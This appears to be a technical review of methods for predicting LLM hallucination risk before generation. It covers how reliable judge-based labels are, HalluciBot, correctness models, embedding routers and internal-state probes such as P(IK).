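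None of the collections in the table covers the strongest models of late 2026. Arana and colleagues sampled Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more recent than GPT-4o, but used only 130 prompts. A team that wants to use old labels with a new model can first relabel a random subset and see how many labels change. Relabelling 1,000 queries would cost at most about $31 at the GPT-4o rates above, assuming HalluciBot's average of 1,900 tokens per query, though a model that reasons at length before answering would use many more tokens.

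## Do the automatic checks behind the labels agree with people?

Sampled labels rely on a program to check each answer, and taking more samples can't correct the program's systematic mistakes. Several teams have compared such checks with human judgement and found agreement ranging from almost none to 95%. Much of that range comes from different definitions of an error.

### Unsupported or false?

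A reference answer is usually a word or a short phrase, while a chat model often writes a sentence or two, so a check needs some rule for the extra material. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two. Writing R for the reference answer and c for a claim in the model's answer:

- **Reference faithfulness:** the answer is a hallucination if R fails to support any c.
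- **Factual correctness:** the answer is a hallucination if R contradicts any c, or if any c is a specific, checkable statement that is false.

Here is how these rules and a simple string check treat some invented answers to "What is the capital of Australia?", with the reference answer "Canberra".

| Answer | Contains "Canberra"? | Reference faithfulness | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
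| "Canberra" | Right | Right | Right |
| "Canberra, where Parliament has sat since 1927" | Right | Hallucination | Right |
| "Canberra, founded in 1788" | Right | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "Sydney" | Wrong | Hallucination | Hallucination |
| "I'm not sure" | Wrong | Not a hallucination | Not a hallucination |

The date in the second answer is true, but the one-word reference doesn't include it, so the faithfulness rule rejects a correct answer. The string check would even accept "It's Sydney, not Canberra".

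The last row matters for query labels because a model that always declines to answer has a hallucination rate of 1 under string matching and 0 under the factual rule. A team that switches from one check to the other therefore changes what its labels measure.

### An audit of 900 answers

Valjakka and colleagues took about 100 questions each from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B answered each question once, at temperature 0.7. One annotator then labeled all 900 answers for factual correctness, using the reference first and then public sources such as Wikipedia if the reference wasn't enough. The annotator judged 45% of the answers to be hallucinations. A second annotator independently labeled 300 of the 900 answers and agreed with the first on 271, a kappa of 0.808. Kappa was lowest on TruthfulQA, at 0.690.

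The team compared the first annotator's labels with those of several automatic checks. ROUGE-L scores the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and BERTScore compares the texts' embeddings. For both, the team tuned the cutoff on two thirds of the answers and tested it on the rest. An entailment model checked whether the answer followed from the reference. Seven LLM judges were each given a faithfulness prompt and a factual prompt. The factual prompt included the instruction that information missing from the reference is not necessarily wrong.

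In the table, a false positive is a correct answer that the check labels a hallucination, and a false negative is a hallucination that it accepts. The figures combine the published counts for the three models' answers. For the judges, the figure before the arrow is for the faithfulness prompt and the figure after it is for the factual prompt.

| Check | Kappa with annotator | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
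|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | 0.04 | 94% | 1% |
| ROUGE-L | 0.40 | 13% | 49% |
| BERTScore | 0.40 | 29% | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.21 → 0.73 | 76% → 15% | 1% → 12% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.43 → 0.72 | 51% → 12% | 4% → 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.52 → 0.65 | 34% → 13% | 12% → 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.72 → 0.75 | 17% → 11% | 11% → 14% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 36% → 10% | 15% → 34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.51 | 56% → 19% | 12% → 30% |
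| Llama-3-8B | 0.29 → 0.32 | 43% → 5% | 27% → 65% |

The entailment model rejects nearly every correct answer, because a reference of a few words rarely entails a whole sentence. GPT-5.4 does nearly the same under the faithfulness prompt, flagging 144 of Mistral's 147 correct answers, so even a strong judge can mislabel correct answers when the rule is badly chosen. Claude Opus 4.7 apparently applied the same prompt more leniently.

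The factual prompt was also longer and more structured, which might have explained the improvement. To test this, Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a short version of the factual prompt and a structured version of the faithfulness prompt. Kappa was 0.71 for the short factual prompt and 0.74 for the structured one, compared with 0.41 and 0.31 for the two faithfulness prompts. In another test, they removed the extra material from answers before judging them for faithfulness, and the false-positive rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%. So added detail causes many of the false positives, though evidently not all.

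Every judge missed more hallucinations under the factual prompt, and Llama-3-8B missed 65%. Yet all seven judges had passed a test of six simple cases, including a correct answer with a true added detail, so a few handmade examples are not enough to validate a judge.

The judges agreed with the annotator less often on longer answers. The three best judges disagreed on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens, but on 18–19% of complete answers of 96 tokens or more. Another 258 answers, mostly to TruthfulQA questions, hit a length limit and stopped mid-text, and agreement on these was lower still.

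On complete answers, the three best judges agreed with the annotator almost as well as a second annotator did, with kappas of 0.79 to 0.81 under the factual prompt, compared with 0.83. The gap was much larger on cut-off answers, where the judges' kappas were 0.53 to 0.58 and the second annotator's was 0.75. Valjakka and colleagues conclude that every automatic method agrees with a person substantially less than two people agree with each other, which is too pessimistic for short answers.

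The human labels contain mistakes too. The two annotators disagreed on 9.7% of answers, close to the 9.5% expected if each independently mislabeled 5%. Some of the judges' apparent errors may therefore be mistakes by the annotator.

### The usual ROUGE cutoff

Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.3, a common choice in research on hallucination detection. Answers that score below the cutoff count as wrong, so a correct answer can fail because it is written as a full sentence. With "Canberra" as the reference, "The capital city of Australia is Canberra" has a precision of 1/7 and a recall of 1, which gives it a failing score of 0.25.

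Three annotators judged 200 answers that Mistral-7B had given to questions from Google searches. Their agreement with each other was high, with a kappa of 0.799. The published results fit the following counts, with refusals treated as wrong:

| | 70 wrong answers | 130 correct answers | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as judge | 67 caught | 24 wrongly flagged | 0.72 |
| ROUGE-L | 67 caught | 100 wrongly flagged | 0.14 |

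One passage of the paper describes ROUGE as precise but prone to missing hallucinations. The abstract and the results table instead show it as imprecise but unlikely to miss them, and the table is internally consistent.

Janiak and colleagues chose the 200 items to include many on which ROUGE and the judge conflicted, so these aren't the error rates for ordinary answers. When two yes-or-no checks conflict, exactly one is right, so a sample with many conflicts exaggerates the error rate of the check that is usually wrong in those cases. The study is good evidence that the judge is better than ROUGE at this cutoff, but only weak evidence of the size of the difference.

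In the audit by Valjakka and colleagues, ROUGE-L erred in the opposite direction, rejecting few correct answers but missing about half the hallucinations. This is probably because the cutoffs that best matched the annotator were so low, between 0.03 and 0.10, that a wrong answer could pass by sharing a word or two with the reference. A reader therefore can't tell which way a team's labels err just from knowing that it used ROUGE-L.

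### Why some studies report higher agreement

Fujikawa and Sato (2026) report in *Max-pooling Network Revisited* that GPT-5 mini, used as a judge, agreed with human labels on TruthfulQA 95.3% of the time. This is surprising given the audit, where the same judge's kappas on TruthfulQA were between 0.48 and 0.66 even with the factual prompt. The audit's two human annotators agreed on only 85.9% of TruthfulQA answers.

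The judging tasks in the two studies must have differed in difficulty. In the audit, most TruthfulQA answers ran to the length limit, and one false detail was enough for an answer to count as a hallucination. The 95.3% is also raw agreement, which isn't corrected for chance. It would correspond to a kappa of 0.91 if half the answers were wrong, but only 0.74 if a tenth were.

Fujikawa and Sato also clean their labels in a way that would cause problems for query-level work. When the judge marks an answer wrong against the reference, it checks the answer again using its own knowledge, and the team discards the answer if it now seems factual. Of 4,000 training answers from Llama-3.3-70B to SQuAD questions without their passages, 3,046 remained after cleaning, including 1,353 labelled "hallucinated". If the second check removed all 954 missing answers, it overturned 41% of the judge's initial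 rejections.

Dropping doubtful answers is reasonable when training a detector on single answers, but it distorts a hallucination rate. If a query has two right answers, two wrong ones and two doubtful ones, dropping the doubtful ones gives a rate of 0.5, while the true rate could be from 0.33 to 0.67.

*CrossHallu* (Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman, 2026) checked GPT-4o's labels for English and Arabic answers against those of one bilingual annotator, who did not see GPT-4o's labels. The two agreed on 91.1% of 180 answers (kappa 0.82). The prompts asked for concise answers, which probably made agreement easier. GPT-4o was instructed to count every "I don't know" as correct, so these labels again measure something different from a failure rate.

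The way Alansari and colleagues chose the 180 answers also makes the result look better. The judge had labeled half of them "hallucinated", but hallucinations were the majority in much of the full data. Suppose the 16 disagreements were split evenly between the two halves. The false-positive rate in the balanced sample would then be 9%. If the judge flagged 80% of all answers and each label was as reliable as in the sample, the false-positive rate in the full data would be 28%. Kappa would fall to 0.75, while raw agreement would still be 91.1%.

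### The 100 answers behind the GPT-4o labels

For their 2026 study of query wording, Watson and colleagues tuned the weights of their correctness score on 100 human-labeled items. They tried many combinations of the LLM judge, fuzzy string similarity and BLEU, and used AUROC to measure how well each one ranked the items. BLEU alone had the lowest AUROC. Raising or lowering the judge's weight by 0.2 changed AUROC by less than 0.5%, which they take as a sign of robustness.

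That test doesn't measure the judge's own false-positive and false-negative rates, which matter because the judge's vote alone decides each label. Watson and colleagues don't report these rates.

A hundred items are too few to estimate the judge's error rates precisely. If 50 of the items were correct answers and the judge accepted every one, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 5.8%, by the same 95% bound that applies to zero errors in a query's samples. If the 100 items were spread evenly over the 16 sets of queries, each set would have only about six, far too few to detect that the judge fails on one kind of question. The study applied the resulting score to about 2.2 million answers.

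### From wrong verdicts to wrong query labels

Suppose a query has hallucination rate p, and the check has a false-positive rate FPR and a false-negative rate FNR. A sampled answer gets a "wrong" verdict either because it is wrong and the check catches it or because it is right and the check rejects it. The expected observed rate is therefore

q = p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR

More samples bring the observed rate closer to q, not to p.

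Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate judge in the 900-answer audit, with an FPR of 10.8% and an FNR of 14.5% under the factual prompt. Errors at these levels pull the measured hallucination rates toward the middle of the range. A query that the model always answers correctly has an expected measured rate of 0.11, one with a true rate of 0.10 comes out at 0.18, and one that the model always gets wrong comes out at 0.86.

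An average over the dataset can hide disagreements between the automatic check and a human annotator. Claude marked 44.1% of the 900 answers as hallucinations, and the annotator marked 44.6%. These rates are close because 54 false positives nearly cancelled 58 false negatives. The two kinds of error affect different queries, so they don't cancel within each query's label.

Any-error labels are especially sensitive to false positives. On a query that the model always answers correctly, independent false positives have the same effect as real errors at the same rate. At an FPR of 5%, the chance of a "yes" is 26% with six samples, 40% with ten and 79% with 30. At Claude's FPR of 10.8%, the chance is 50% with six samples. These are also the chances that the query loses its "safe" triage label.

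HalluciBot's string check must do better than that on at least some queries. On the multiple-choice version of SciQ, it marked none of the six answers wrong for 77% of queries. If its errors are independent, it can have rejected at most about 4.3% of correct answers, even if GPT-3.5 made no mistakes. The counts don't give a similar limit on how many wrong answers the check accepts.

But independence is a doubtful assumption. A model often words its answer similarly each time, so a check that rejects the wording once may reject it again. Earlier work on repeated verdicts from language-model judges found strong correlations of this kind. The table compares three invented cases, each with an average FPR of 5%, six samples per query, and only queries that the model always answers correctly.

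| How the false positives arise | Any-error label "yes" | Triage label "risky" |
|---|---|---|
| Every answer has an independent 5% chance of rejection | 26% of queries | under 0.01% |
| One query in eight has a wording that the check always rejects, and the model uses it 40% of the time | 12% | 2% |
| One query in 20 has such a wording, and the model uses it every time | 5% | 5% |

When the model repeats a wording that the automatic check misjudges, fewer queries get a false label, but those labels are much further from the true rate. If every sample for a query uses that wording, a true hallucination rate of 0 becomes an observed rate of 1, and the query looks like one the model cannot answer. Someone has to read the answers to find the mistake, because drawing more samples won't expose it.

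The checker's error rate also varies with the model being graded, which can distort comparisons between models. Under the factual prompt, Claude rejected 16% of Mistral-7B's correct answers but 7% of Gemma-2-9B's. If both models always answered a query correctly, six independent samples would still give it an any-error "yes" 66% of the time for Mistral and 35% for Gemma.

### Correcting the rates

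If both error rates are known, we can solve the formula for p:

p = (q − FPR)/(1 − FPR − FNR)

Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It works well for averages. If a large group of queries has an observed rate of 0.48, correcting for Claude's error rates gives 0.50.

For a single query with six samples, the corrected rate can fall below 0 or above 1. Zero observed errors gives −0.14, and six gives 1.19. Cutting these values off at 0 and 1 keeps them in range but brings back some bias. The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides by 1 − FPR − FNR. To match the precision of a perfect check, a team would need 1.8 times as many samples with Claude's FPR and FNR, and nearly 20 times as many with those of GPT-5.4 under the faithfulness prompt.

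It is often better to train a risk predictor on the uncorrected rates and apply the formula to its predictions, which are less noisy than individual labels. This assumes that the error rates are the same for all queries, but they differ between long and short answers. Correcting separately for each combination of dataset and answer length would help, but each group would need its own human labels. To estimate an FPR of about 5% to within two percentage points, people would have to check roughly 460 correct answers per group.

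### Noisy labels in training and testing

If FPR and FNR are constant and add up to less than 1, q increases linearly with p. Ranking queries by q then gives the same order as ranking them by p, so a predictor with enough data can still learn which queries are riskier.

When the check's error rates vary by query, the labels can rank queries in the wrong order. Suppose one query has a true hallucination rate of zero but calls for long answers, and the check wrongly rejects 20% of them. Its expected labeled rate is 0.20. Another query has a true rate of 0.10 and short answers, for which the check has an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 15%, so its expected labeled rate is about 0.10. A predictor trained on these labels would learn to rate the first query as riskier.

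There is some evidence that this kind of noise does more harm in practice. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, built a benchmark of 3,224 human-labeled examples in which models answered from supplied documents. They released it with four sets of deliberately noisy training labels, some with random errors and some with errors that depend on the example. The example-dependent errors significantly hindered the detectors, unlike the random ones. These detectors examined finished answers, so the effect may differ in size for predictors that see only the query. But the mechanism is the same, and automatic checks tend to make errors that depend on the example.

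Errors in the test labels can change which method appears best. Janiak and colleagues scored the same detectors against ROUGE labels and against labels from their judge. For Mistral-7B on the Google questions, perplexity, which measures how improbable the model found its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.852 with ROUGE labels and 0.584 with the judge's. Semantic entropy fell from 0.836 to 0.729. Perplexity was slightly ahead under one set of labels and far behind under the other. (Janiak and colleagues call the fall in perplexity's score a 45.9% drop, but they divide by the lower figure. Measured from the starting value, it is 31%.)

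If the same faulty check labels both the training and the test data, a predictor can score higher by learning the check's mistakes. Fujikawa and Sato raise this possibility for their own detectors, which is why they compared their judge with human labels. A human-labeled test set would avoid the problem, even if a program produced all the training labels.

### Human labels for whole queries

All these audits compare verdicts on single answers. Valjakka and colleagues have three answers to each question, but each comes from a different model, so they can't be combined into a hallucination rate for any one model. The error rates given above for query labels are therefore calculated from answer-level errors, and they depend heavily on how often the same mistake recurs.

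The best material for a direct test is the human-labeled part of HalluCounter's dataset, which has ten judged responses per query. No published study appears to have compared query labels computed from such judgements with those an automatic check produces from the same responses. With this dataset, the comparison would only require rerunning the check on the existing responses. It would also show how often one misjudged wording determines a query's label.

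## How well can risk be predicted from the text of a query?

A risk predictor can use the text of a query or the internal activations of the model that will answer it. Many companies offer their models only as an online service, so outsiders can see a query but not the activations. HalluciBot uses only the text. Watson and colleagues describe it as the first encoder to estimate a hallucination rate before the model generates an answer. An encoder is a network that turns text into numbers for a classifier and doesn't generate text.

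### How HalluciBot learns

HalluciBot is a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, an encoder from 2019 with about 125 million parameters. Its input is the question, preceded by a tag that marks the query as extractive, multiple-choice or closed-book. The input doesn't include the passage or the answer options, and the training texts average only about 26 tokens. HalluciBot's predictions therefore can't account for whether a passage states the answer plainly or whether the wrong options are tempting.

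The training has four main features:

1. **Class weights.** Errors on the rarer class count for more, in inverse proportion to its frequency. Since 54% of the training queries have an any-error label of "yes", an error on a "no" query counts only 1.17 times as much.
2. **A second output.** HalluciBot also predicts the consensus label, and the training loss combines the errors on both outputs.
3. **Platt calibration.** After training, a fitted S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(az + b)), converts the raw score z into a probability. The validation set determines a and b.
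4. **A tuned threshold.** Watson and colleagues tried every cutoff from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.001 and kept the one with the highest validation F1. HalluciBot flags a query if the estimated chance of at least one wrong answer is above 0.341.

The test results after each step are:

| Version | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa on the question alone | 66.1% | 74.4% | 65.3% | 69.6% |
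| + scenario tag | 69.0% | 78.4% | 66.0% | 71.7% |
| + consensus output | 68.7% | 77.7% | 66.2% | 71.5% |
| + Platt calibration | 69.5% | 75.6% | 71.7% | 73.6% |
| + threshold of 0.341 | 69.5% | 70.3% | 82.6% | 76.0% |

The scenario tag accounts for most of the gain in accuracy. It raises F1 by 10.3 points on the validation set but only 2.1 on the test set, where nearly all queries are multiple-choice. The consensus output makes almost no difference. The final version of a larger RoBERTa, with 355 million parameters, did no better, reaching 69.4% accuracy and 75.6% F1.

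Platt calibration raised HalluciBot's recall by moving more queries above the default cutoff of 0.5, and the tuned threshold then put still more queries above the cutoff. Watson and colleagues credit calibration with better discrimination of borderline queries, but it applies a rising curve to the scores, which leaves the queries in the same order and so can't make HalluciBot better at ranking them.

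### Compared with always saying "yes"

In the test set, 13,548 of the 22,854 queries have at least one wrong answer. A rule that flags every query would therefore do quite well:

| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalluciBot | 69.5% | 70.3% | 82.6% | 76.0% |
| Always "yes" | 59.3% | 59.3% | 100% | 74.4% |

HalluciBot is about ten points more accurate than this rule, but its F1 is only 1.6 points higher. Before the threshold was tuned, its F1 was lower than the rule's. Its lead on the validation set is larger, at 12 points in accuracy and four in F1, but that set was also used to calibrate the model and choose the threshold.

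Watson and colleagues call the 76.0% a macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two classes, but the published precision and recall give 76.0% for the "yes" class alone. From the class counts, the macro F1 should be about 66%, compared with 37% for always saying "yes". The corrected score is lower, but it gives HalluciBot a much larger lead over always saying "yes" than the same comparison using the "yes" class F1.

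The same counts show what the errors look like:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| At least one wrong answer | about 11,190 | about 2,360 |
| All six answers right | about 4,730 | about 4,580 |

HalluciBot flags about half of the queries that GPT-3.5 answered correctly all six times. Of the queries it doesn't flag, about a third had at least one wrong answer. (These counts imply an accuracy of 69.0%. The reported 69.5% fits the version with the default cutoff.)

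F1 is a poor measure of how well HalluciBot ranks queries, and AUROC would be better. The results table doesn't include AUROC, but its last three rows appear to describe one network with three cutoffs, which allows a rough estimate. At those cutoffs, HalluciBot flags 66%, 72% and 83% of risky queries, and 28%, 34% and 51% of safe ones. Joining these points with straight lines gives an AUROC of about 0.71. The true value is probably a little higher, because ROC curves usually bulge above such lines. HalluciBot therefore does pick up some information about risk from the text of a query.

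### Predicting the number of wrong answers

A separate version of HalluciBot predicts how many of the six answers are wrong. Watson and colleagues trained some networks to treat the seven possible counts as unrelated classes and trained others with ordinal regression. In ordinal regression, the network gives each query a single score, and learned cutpoints divide the scores into seven ordered ranges.

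Each network is scored by how often the right count is its first guess, among its first two, or among its first three. The table compares the best network in each column with a rule that ignores the query and always guesses 0, then 6, then 1, the most common counts in the training data.

| | First guess | First two | First three |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalluciBot, validation | 48.0% | 62.6% | 73.0% |
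| Fixed guesses, validation | 38.5% | 61.6% | 72.8% |
| HalluciBot, test | 40.7% | 53.1% | 63.8% |
| Fixed guesses, test | 40.3% | 53.5% | 65.5% |

HalluciBot's first guess is clearly better than the fixed guess on the validation set, but only barely better on the test set. When two or three guesses are allowed, HalluciBot does worse than the fixed guesses on the test set.

These scores somewhat understate HalluciBot's predictive ability, because the exact count depends partly on chance, and a guess of five when the count is six scores no better than a guess of zero. A rank correlation between predicted and observed rates would be more informative. Still, there is no good evidence here that HalluciBot can estimate the hallucination rate of an unfamiliar kind of query.

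### Rewriting, ranking and routing

Watson and colleagues propose three ways to use HalluciBot to improve risky queries. In the first two, GPT-3.5 rewrites each query that HalluciBot flags, either without further information or with HalluciBot's estimate as feedback. In the third, GPT-3.5 writes several versions and HalluciBot selects the one with the lowest predicted risk.

| Method | HalluciBot reclassifies the query as safe | Multiple-choice: any answer right | Closed-book: similarity to reference answer |
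|---|---|---|---|
| Uninformed rewrite | 14.8% | 92.9% | 41.7 |
| Informed rewrite | 30.2% | 94.3% | 46.9 |
| Informed rewrite, with consensus | 31.9% | 90.2% | 57.5 |
| Best of several | 50.6% | 95.2% | 47.4 |
| Best of several, with consensus | 51.4% | 95.7% | 55.9 |

The results in the first column are circular because HalluciBot both guides the rewriting and scores the rewritten queries. A new wording may get a lower score without being any easier for GPT-3.5 to answer. Choosing the lowest of several scores also guarantees some improvement, even if the scores differ only by chance. If each rewrite had an independent 30.2% chance of being reclassified as safe, two attempts would be enough to reach 51%.

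Reclassification also appears to be a poor guide to accuracy. In the table, informed rewriting with consensus has twice the reclassification rate of uninformed rewriting, but its multiple-choice accuracy is 2.7 points lower.

The abstract of the HalluciBot paper reports an "output accuracy" of 95.7%. This measure counts a query as solved if any of several answers, apparently five, is right, so it isn't the chance that a user gets a correct answer. Random guessing among four options would score 76%. In the data behind HalluciBot's labels, at least one of six answers was right for 91.6% of multiple-choice queries, without using HalluciBot.

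The fairer comparison is with the 92.9% for uninformed rewriting. A gain of 2.8 points on roughly 10,000 queries is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could come from more varied answers, which would raise this score even if each answer were no more accurate.

The closed-book score can miss errors because it measures how similar the answers are in meaning to the reference, and a wrong answer can be quite similar to the right one. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both Australian cities.

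Watson and colleagues also report that 46.6% of the test set would skip rewriting because HalluciBot classifies those queries as safe. That figure doesn't fit the tuned threshold, at which HalluciBot classifies only about 30% of queries as safe. A company couldn't expect to get the 82.6% recall and also skip rewriting for 46.6% of queries at the same threshold.

The routing experiment switched 948 closed-book test queries that HalluciBot had flagged to the extractive scenario. HalluciBot then reclassified 60.0% as safe, compared with 9.7% when GPT-3.5 only rewrote them. Since HalluciBot never receives the passage, the switch seems to have changed only the scenario tag in its input. GPT-3.5 usually answers better with a passage, so switching to extractive answering is sensible in general, but HalluciBot can't predict whether a search would find a useful passage for a particular query.

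An independent test would directly measure GPT-3.5's error rate on each flagged query in its original wording, in a randomly chosen rewrite, and in the rewrite that HalluciBot prefers from the same set. Researchers would first have to confirm that all three versions have the same correct answer. GPT-3.5 would then answer each version the same number of times, and a grader validated against human labels would mark the answers without information about how each wording was chosen. With one answer per query and different queries in each group, about 1,600 queries per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 50% to 45%. Testing all three wordings of the same queries should require fewer queries.

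### Generalized Correctness Models

Later text-based predictors use much larger networks, which may contain enough knowledge to estimate how hard a question is. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with more than 60 times as many parameters as HalluciBot. They trained it on records of how other models, the target models, performed on past questions. Each target model answered each question once, and an LLM judge with access to the reference answer graded the response.

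The main version of the predictor takes the question, the target's name and the target's answer as input. It uses the probability it assigns to the word "yes" to estimate the chance that the answer is correct. Xiao and colleagues' "answerless" version takes only the question and the target's name. This version is a risk predictor like HalluciBot, because it can run before the target generates an answer.

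Xiao and colleagues compared two ways to train it. A specific model learns from the record of one target, with about 10,000 questions from MMLU. A general model learns from the records of eight targets on the same questions. For the target Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on about 3,500 new MMLU questions was:

| What the predictor reads | Specific model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.735 | 0.781 |
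| Question and chosen option | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full answer | 0.857 | 0.890 |

Giving the predictor the full answer raises AUROC by more than 0.1, so a predictor that runs before generation lacks a good deal of useful information. Without the answer, the general model's AUROC is still 0.046 higher than the specific model's. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to overlap in the questions that are hard for different models.

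Part of the general model's lead may come from longer training, since it had eight times as many examples. When the researchers trained both kinds of model until overfitting began, with the full answer shown, the gap shrank from 0.033 to 0.018. They don't report the same test for the version without the answer.

The answerless predictors are also well calibrated. Their average gap between predicted and actual success rates was 3.0 percentage points for the specific model and 2.4 for the general one.

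In another experiment, Xiao and colleagues trained three larger models to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU without seeing the answers. A trivial rule that always predicts "correct" is right as often as the model whose success it predicts.

| Target | Always predict "correct" | Three trained predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.5% | 82.7–83.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 78.3% | 77.4–78.2% |
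| Gemma-3-27B | 78.8% | 78.4–79.1% |

The success rates may come from a slightly different set of questions, so small differences don't matter, and none of the nine predictors clearly beats the trivial rule. Their predictions are still informative about risk. The Qwen and Llama predictors had AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.76 on the Qwen and Llama targets. But the nine predictors rarely give a strong model less than a 50% chance of success. A router can still use the difference between a 95% and a 65% chance, even though both round to "correct".

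Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have no reliable advantage over other models in predicting their own success. Without seeing the answer, Qwen2.5-72B predicted its own results with an AUROC of 0.763, and Llama-3-70B predicted Qwen's with 0.732. For Llama's results, however, Qwen scored 0.753 and Llama itself 0.747. In each of the three pairs of models for which they give these AUROCs, self-prediction was better on average by only 0.005 to 0.013, which could easily be chance. This suggests that an outside model can predict risk from a query's text about as well as the target model can when both are fine-tuned on the same record of results.

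The general model also worked for two targets absent from its training data. Its AUROC was 0.876 for Phi-3-mini and 0.877 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.853 and 0.876 for models trained specifically for each target.

Moving from MMLU to TriviaQA was harder. The general model matched the AUROC of a specific model trained on TriviaQA (0.896 against 0.895), but its calibration error was 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the specific model. Recalibrating the general model on 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced its error to 3.1 points.

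The predictor saw the target's answer in all of these transfer tests. It could therefore succeed by recognising wrong answers, a skill that should carry over well to new models. The tests didn't measure how well the version that doesn't see the answer would transfer.

Unlike HalluciBot's labels, these rest on a single answer per question, so the records can't confirm an estimated success rate for any individual question.

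### Routers that read only the query

Query routers are probably the most common use of text-based success prediction. A simple router converts the query into an embedding, finds the most similar queries in its training data, and looks up which models answered those correctly and at what cost.

Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*, tested this approach on RouterBench and SPROUT, each of which combines several benchmarks, or "families". When the training data included the query's family, over 95% of the query's 100 nearest neighbours came from that family, and looking up neighbours worked as well as many routers that were more complex.

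They then removed one family at a time from the training data and used it as the test set. The table gives the utility, which is the correctness score minus a penalty for cost, averaged over 13 penalty levels.

| Router | RouterBench | SPROUT |
|---|---|---|
| Always the best single model | 0.6618 | 0.7575 |
| 100 nearest neighbours, text embedding | 0.6615 | 0.7529 |
| Weighted average of families, text embedding | 0.7006 | 0.7603 |
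| 100 nearest neighbours, Qwen2.5-7B activations | 0.7007 | 0.7731 |

On unfamiliar tasks, the neighbours found with the text embedding didn't help in choosing a model. Averaging results over whole families, weighted by how closely the query resembled each one, worked better. Replacing the text embedding with activations from Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model that processes the query but doesn't answer it, also worked better. This last method still needs only the text of the query, not access to the candidate models.

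*Scout Before You Route* uses a similar design, in which a 4-billion-parameter model reads each query. A text-embedding model of the same size predicted success less well on every dataset tested, so performance depends on the kind of model and not only on its size.

Both studies found that routing was better at saving money than at raising accuracy. When Torti and colleagues set the cost penalty to zero, no router beat the best single model on unfamiliar tasks. In *Scout Before You Route*, the router at its most accurate setting scored 0.2 to 2.7 points below the best single model on seven of nine datasets. At lower accuracy targets, it cost 15–47% less than an equally accurate random mix of models on six datasets and tied with the mix on the other three.

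Most routers learn from one recorded answer per model to each query. Torti and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own data and in the literature. Using a single answer can make routing look more promising than it is. Suppose two models each have a 90% chance of answering every query correctly, independently of each other. With one answer from each, at least one is right on 99% of queries, so a perfect router appears to gain nine points over either model alone. Routing could not actually gain anything, because both models are equally likely to be right on every query.

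Lugoloobi and colleagues avoid this problem by training on success rates from repeated answers, but their predictor takes the model's activations as input. The closest text-only match to HalluciBot's approach is *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026), a paper on choosing the solved examples that go before a query. The target model answers each training query several times, each time after a different random set of examples. The share of successful runs places the query in one of four levels, and an encoder learns to predict that level from the query's text alone.

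For three of the levels, a second encoder then estimates whether a particular set of examples will lead to a correct answer. For each question, only the examples vary, as in Gekhman and colleagues' study of known and unknown facts.

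## How well can risk be predicted from the model's internal state?

Before a language model writes anything, it processes the whole query in one pass. At each layer, this pass produces a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token. In the model that *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) examines, each token has 29 lists of 2,048 numbers each. Most probes read the hidden state of the last token. A token's state can depend only on that token and the tokens before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the entire query. The model also computes the first word of its answer from this token.

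The simplest probe is a logistic regression:

p̂ = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of learned weights, b is a learned constant, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to labelled queries and leave the language model unchanged, or "frozen". A probe that works shows that the hidden state contains information about risk, but it doesn't show whether the model uses that information when it answers.

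### P(IK)

The idea of predicting risk from a model's internal state goes back at least to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022). The team trained models of up to 52 billion parameters to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. They added an extra output to each model and read it at the last token of the question. To make the labels, they drew 30 answers to each TriviaQA question at temperature 1.

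If k of the 30 answers are right, the question contributes this loss:

−[k ln P(IK) + (30 − k) ln(1 − P(IK))]

The loss is lowest when P(IK) equals k/30, so the output is trained to predict the success rate, which is one minus the hallucination rate. Training adjusted the whole model along with the new output, so P(IK) is not strictly a probe. A company would probably need to run the modified model alongside the original.

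On new TriviaQA questions, the larger models' estimates were very well calibrated. The table shows how the 52-billion-parameter model performed on other datasets. For AUROC, a question counts as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers are correct. The Brier score is the average squared error of the predicted probabilities. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

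| Test questions | Trained on TriviaQA only (AUROC / Brier) | Trained on the first four tasks (AUROC / Brier) |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 / 0.151 | 0.873 / 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 / 0.194 | 0.987 / 0.042 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 0.606 / 0.431 | 0.853 / 0.108 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 / 0.164 | 0.881 / 0.109 |
| GSM8K (mathematics word problems) | 0.624 / 0.200 | 0.752 / 0.121 |

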